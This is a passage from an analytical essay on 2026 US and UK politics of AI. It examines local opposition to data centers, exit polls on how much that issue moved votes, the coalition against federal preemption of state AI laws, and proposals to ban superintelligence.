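The towns that voted were not typical, because in some of them residents had already organized to get a measure on the ballot. But national exit polls by NBC and CBS found similar opposition, with 76% of voters in each poll opposing a data center in their community. In the CBS poll, majorities of Democrats (87%), independents (78%) and Republicans (62%) were opposed.

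The campaigns are also large. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch had identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states. One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition had blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. The figures for the next three months were 45 projects and $68 billion. These totals combine permanent refusals with delays, which may cost a developer much less. Data Center Watch sells reports on the opposition, so it benefits if the opposition looks important.

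Some campaigns against data centers won less than they wanted. In Box Elder County, Utah, about 1,100 people came to a meeting on the huge Stratos project, but the commissioners approved it (Waging Nonviolence, 2026). The county then passed a six-month moratorium, too late to affect Stratos. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium because it had no exemption for a project already under construction, according to 404 Media's *An Incomplete List of Successful Anti Data Center Legislation*. By August, however, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

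### Did data centers decide votes?

Over half of voters in the exit polls said data centers were a major factor in their vote, but few called them the most important issue. Lundry collected the main results:

| Poll | What people said about data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | A crucial or major factor in their vote (asked about AI and data centers) | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | A crucial factor | About 25% |
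| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| TrueDot | The most important issue in their vote | 3% |

In a split-sample experiment with 1,952 registered voters, TrueDot asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and 33% said yes, 24 points lower than the share reporting any influence in the first half. The margin of error for that difference is about four points, so chance can't explain it. OpenAI paid for the poll and had an interest in a low figure, but the 33% is probably closer to the truth because the yes-or-no question made it easy to say that data centers hadn't mattered.

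The NBC figure also seems less impressive when compared with others from the same poll, in which government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90% of voters and the cost of living was for 89%.

The evidence that the data center issue helped Democrats is mixed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. But Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers, and most Republicans who opposed them still voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. The advocacy group Climate Power released that poll, and people can prefer a party on an issue without basing their vote on it.

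Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But *Reason*, a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, points out that Democrats who advertised on the issue tended to do worse than those who didn't. One possible explanation is that Republicans were campaigning against data centers too. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reports that Tom Tiffany, the Republican candidate for governor of Wisconsin, called his opponent "data center David Crowley" in ads. Democrats may also have run more of these ads in races that were already difficult.

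The issue of data centers may have won Democrats some votes, but nobody can say how many because Republicans were unpopular that year for many other reasons.

### Do worries about power bills lead to rules on AI models?

Most people who oppose data centers don't give AI as their reason. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) asked 1,000 Americans to explain their views in their own words. Environmental damage or the use of natural resources came up in 28% of responses, land use and local disruption in 15%, and utility bills in 10%. Distrust of AI and the industry came up in 13%. In TrueDot's poll, 15% named AI harms as their main worry about data centers, compared with 23% for higher electricity bills.

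Some people want AI to advance but don't support having data centers near them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of President Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules. Only 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home. At least a quarter of these MAGA supporters (55 − 29 = 26) wanted development to continue but did not support a nearby data center.

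Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that data centers have become a proxy for wider fears about AI. Residents can't easily stop a company from releasing a model, but they can fight the local permits a data center needs. The directors of the UMass Poll reject the claim that opposition is a proxy for fear of AI, and their evidence is stronger because they asked people for their reasons. But some people who cite water as a reason may also distrust AI and give the most practical objection first.

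State politicians have responded mainly to the local complaints. By September, 30 state legislatures had introduced or adopted measures on data centers' location, electricity or water use, according to TechSpot. PBS News' *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* reports that some governors had halted sales tax exemptions for new projects. Other states wanted data centers to pay for their own electricity and disclose more about their operations. Meeting all of these demands would not prevent a company from training a dangerous model.

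Local refusals to allow data centers might slow AI down even without rules on models. A single refusal probably wouldn't, since a company can build elsewhere, and the online discussion *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool* includes the objection that demand for data centers is so high that AI companies would just pay more. Hundreds of refusals could cause longer delays. Between April and June, opponents blocked or delayed more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. A delay would help only if someone used the extra time to make AI safer.

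National politics offers a more promising route. Four survey researchers, including two directors of the UMass Poll, argue in Talking Points Memo that the backlash gives Democrats an incentive to regulate AI in the new Congress. Their argument is compatible with the poll's finding, because voters angry about power bills can weaken the industry politically even if they have no view on model testing.

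Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have tried to connect the two issues more directly with a bill to pause data center construction nationwide. Food & Water Watch supports the bill as a way to protect communities (*The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers*, 2026). Our Revolution, a political group that grew out of Sanders's 2016 campaign, says the pause would last until Congress sets clear protections. Those protections could include rules on AI models. In polling by the AI Policy Institute, support for a local ban fell when the data center's AI systems had to follow safety rules, which suggests that some opponents might accept construction in exchange for such rules.

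So far, then, opposition to data centers has mostly led to planning refusals and utility rules.

### Who joined the fight against preemption?

The campaign against a federal ban on state AI laws brought together people who wanted very different laws. In 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ban, and 17 Republican governors signed another. Children's groups wanted to protect laws on chatbots, musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations, and AI safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate the most advanced models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the ban.

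Andreessen Horowitz and several of the largest technology companies stayed out because they wanted a single set of national rules. Some conservatives agreed, arguing that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies in the race with China.

The opponents of preemption could each defend their own law by defending the states' right to pass laws at all, so they didn't need to agree on what an AI law should contain. The compromise draft of June 2026 put more strain on the alliance, because it offered audits of leading AI companies in exchange for a freeze on state laws about AI development. Such a deal could win over people who fear a catastrophe while leaving consumer groups with less than they had before. It didn't divide the alliance, partly because at least one safety group thought the draft's protections against advanced AI were too weak, but a stronger version might.

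### From a statement on superintelligence to a bill

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. On the right, they included the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

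The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the statement. Some had said openly that their companies were trying to build superintelligence, so signing would have meant calling for a ban on their own work. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047 who helped write a poll question about the bill, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy.

The statement's vagueness probably helped it attract so many different people. Signatories didn't have to say which systems were too powerful, who would decide, or how to stop other countries from building them. A religious conservative could sign because he thought people shouldn't try to create a superior mind, and a computer scientist could sign because she expected people to lose control of one.

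Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had to be more specific in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in Reason, objects that the ban would reach systems people already use. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

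The bill's two authors are on the left, whereas the statement had prominent supporters on the right. Sanders's name may make those supporters harder to win over, since mentioning him lowered Republican support for a different AI proposal in Verasight's experiment. Many people who want to delay superintelligence may also prefer a milder law, as most voters did in the AI Policy Institute's poll when they could choose safety standards instead of a ban.

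### Why hasn't AI divided the parties?

Politicians may have avoided AI because taking a strong position on it excites few voters. Battiston and colleagues found that parties in Europe and the United States rarely mentioned AI and automation in their platforms or social media posts. Yet among their respondents who read no political statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

Their experiment with a fictional politician's statements offers a possible explanation. A party that takes up a divisive issue usually hopes to excite its own side. But optimists about AI and automation responded more to the pessimistic statement, and pessimists more to the optimistic one, which brought the two groups closer together. Reading a statement also reduced support for the one-sided petitions. Of the roughly 340 people who signed a petition, 52% chose the balanced one, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the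 optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may also make parties cautious. Voters don't know how AI will affect them, and many know little about the technology. Only 24% of respondents who read no statement correctly said that large language models work by prediction. A party that promises to protect workers from AI could look foolish if the technology creates jobs, and one that celebrates AI could lose support if unemployment rises.

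The results were similar in the United States, Germany and Italy, despite their very different party systems. But the experiment gave respondents no real leader to follow or reject. It dealt with AI's economic effects and took place in late 2024, before data centers became a major political issue. The results help explain why parties were slow to take sides, but they don't show that AI will stay nonpartisan once well-known politicians adopt positions on it. Even on data centers, which majorities in both parties oppose, CBS found a 25-point gap between Democrats and Republicans.

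### Billionaires as a common opponent

A British study suggests that people at opposite ends of the political spectrum can unite against the power of wealthy technology owners. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,911 adults from December 2025. The message that AI regulation would rein in billionaires' power was the only one tested that appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform UK. A majority of Reform voters preferred it to a pro-business alternative.

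The message fits what many Britons already believe. In the same survey, 68% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, while 10% expected it to benefit mainly working people and the middle class. In the United States, Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) makes a similar case from the left. It describes local data center protests as the start of a working-class movement against technology billionaires.

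But the result is stronger evidence of a shared opponent than of a shared policy. Green voters might want higher taxes on technology companies, while Reform voters might mainly want less foreign control over British data. The message may also be less necessary than it seems, because most supporters of both parties probably wanted regulation already. In Stone's survey, 85% of Britons wanted strong laws to make AI safe, compared with 10% who preferred to trust companies. The message might make supporters more enthusiastic, but a choice between two statements can't measure that.

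Attacking billionaires could also drive away useful allies. Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047, and Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A coalition based on hostility to rich technology owners would find it awkward to accept such help.

### What the partners fear

People who worry about extinction fear that a broad alliance will dilute their demands. Legislators could pass a law on children's chatbots, claim to have dealt with AI and move on. Similarly, if a data center developer agrees to pay for its own electricity and recycle its water, many residents may drop their opposition even though their allies in AI safety have gained nothing.

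Campaigners on present harms fear the opposite, that safety groups will use them. When an open letter called for a pause on AI in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers replied that it dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Trippenbach and colleagues openly treat everyday concerns as a route to structural rules on AI. A resident who joined a campaign to protect her water supply could reasonably ask whether her allies in safety groups would accept a data center near her home in return for better safety tests.

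These groups can still agree on some policies. Gebru and her colleagues wanted companies to disclose more about their systems, and safety advocates later supported California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans. One law could require both kinds of disclosure. An alliance is more likely to last if each partner gets something it wants in the same bill than if some are promised a later one.

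Local campaigners may have little interest in a national alliance. Spotlight PA (2026) describes the opposition to data centers as a series of separate fights, with people's motives ranging from light pollution to existential fears about AI. A national group that tried to give them a single message could lose some of the people who made the campaigns successful.

Opponents of regulation argue that the members of alliances like these agree only on what they oppose. That was enough to stop preemption in Congress, where blocking a proposal is easier than passing one, but to write a law on advanced AI they will also have to agree on which models it covers and who enforces it.

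November's local votes partly support this criticism. In Lundry's count, advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers averaged 81% for the restrictive side. Measures that set up a procedure, such as a citywide vote on large developments, averaged only 51%, but there were just five of them and none mentioned data centers, so voters may not have known what was at stake. In Perry, Ohio, a measure that set a condition for large data centers seeking a tax break, rather than banning them, passed with 87%.
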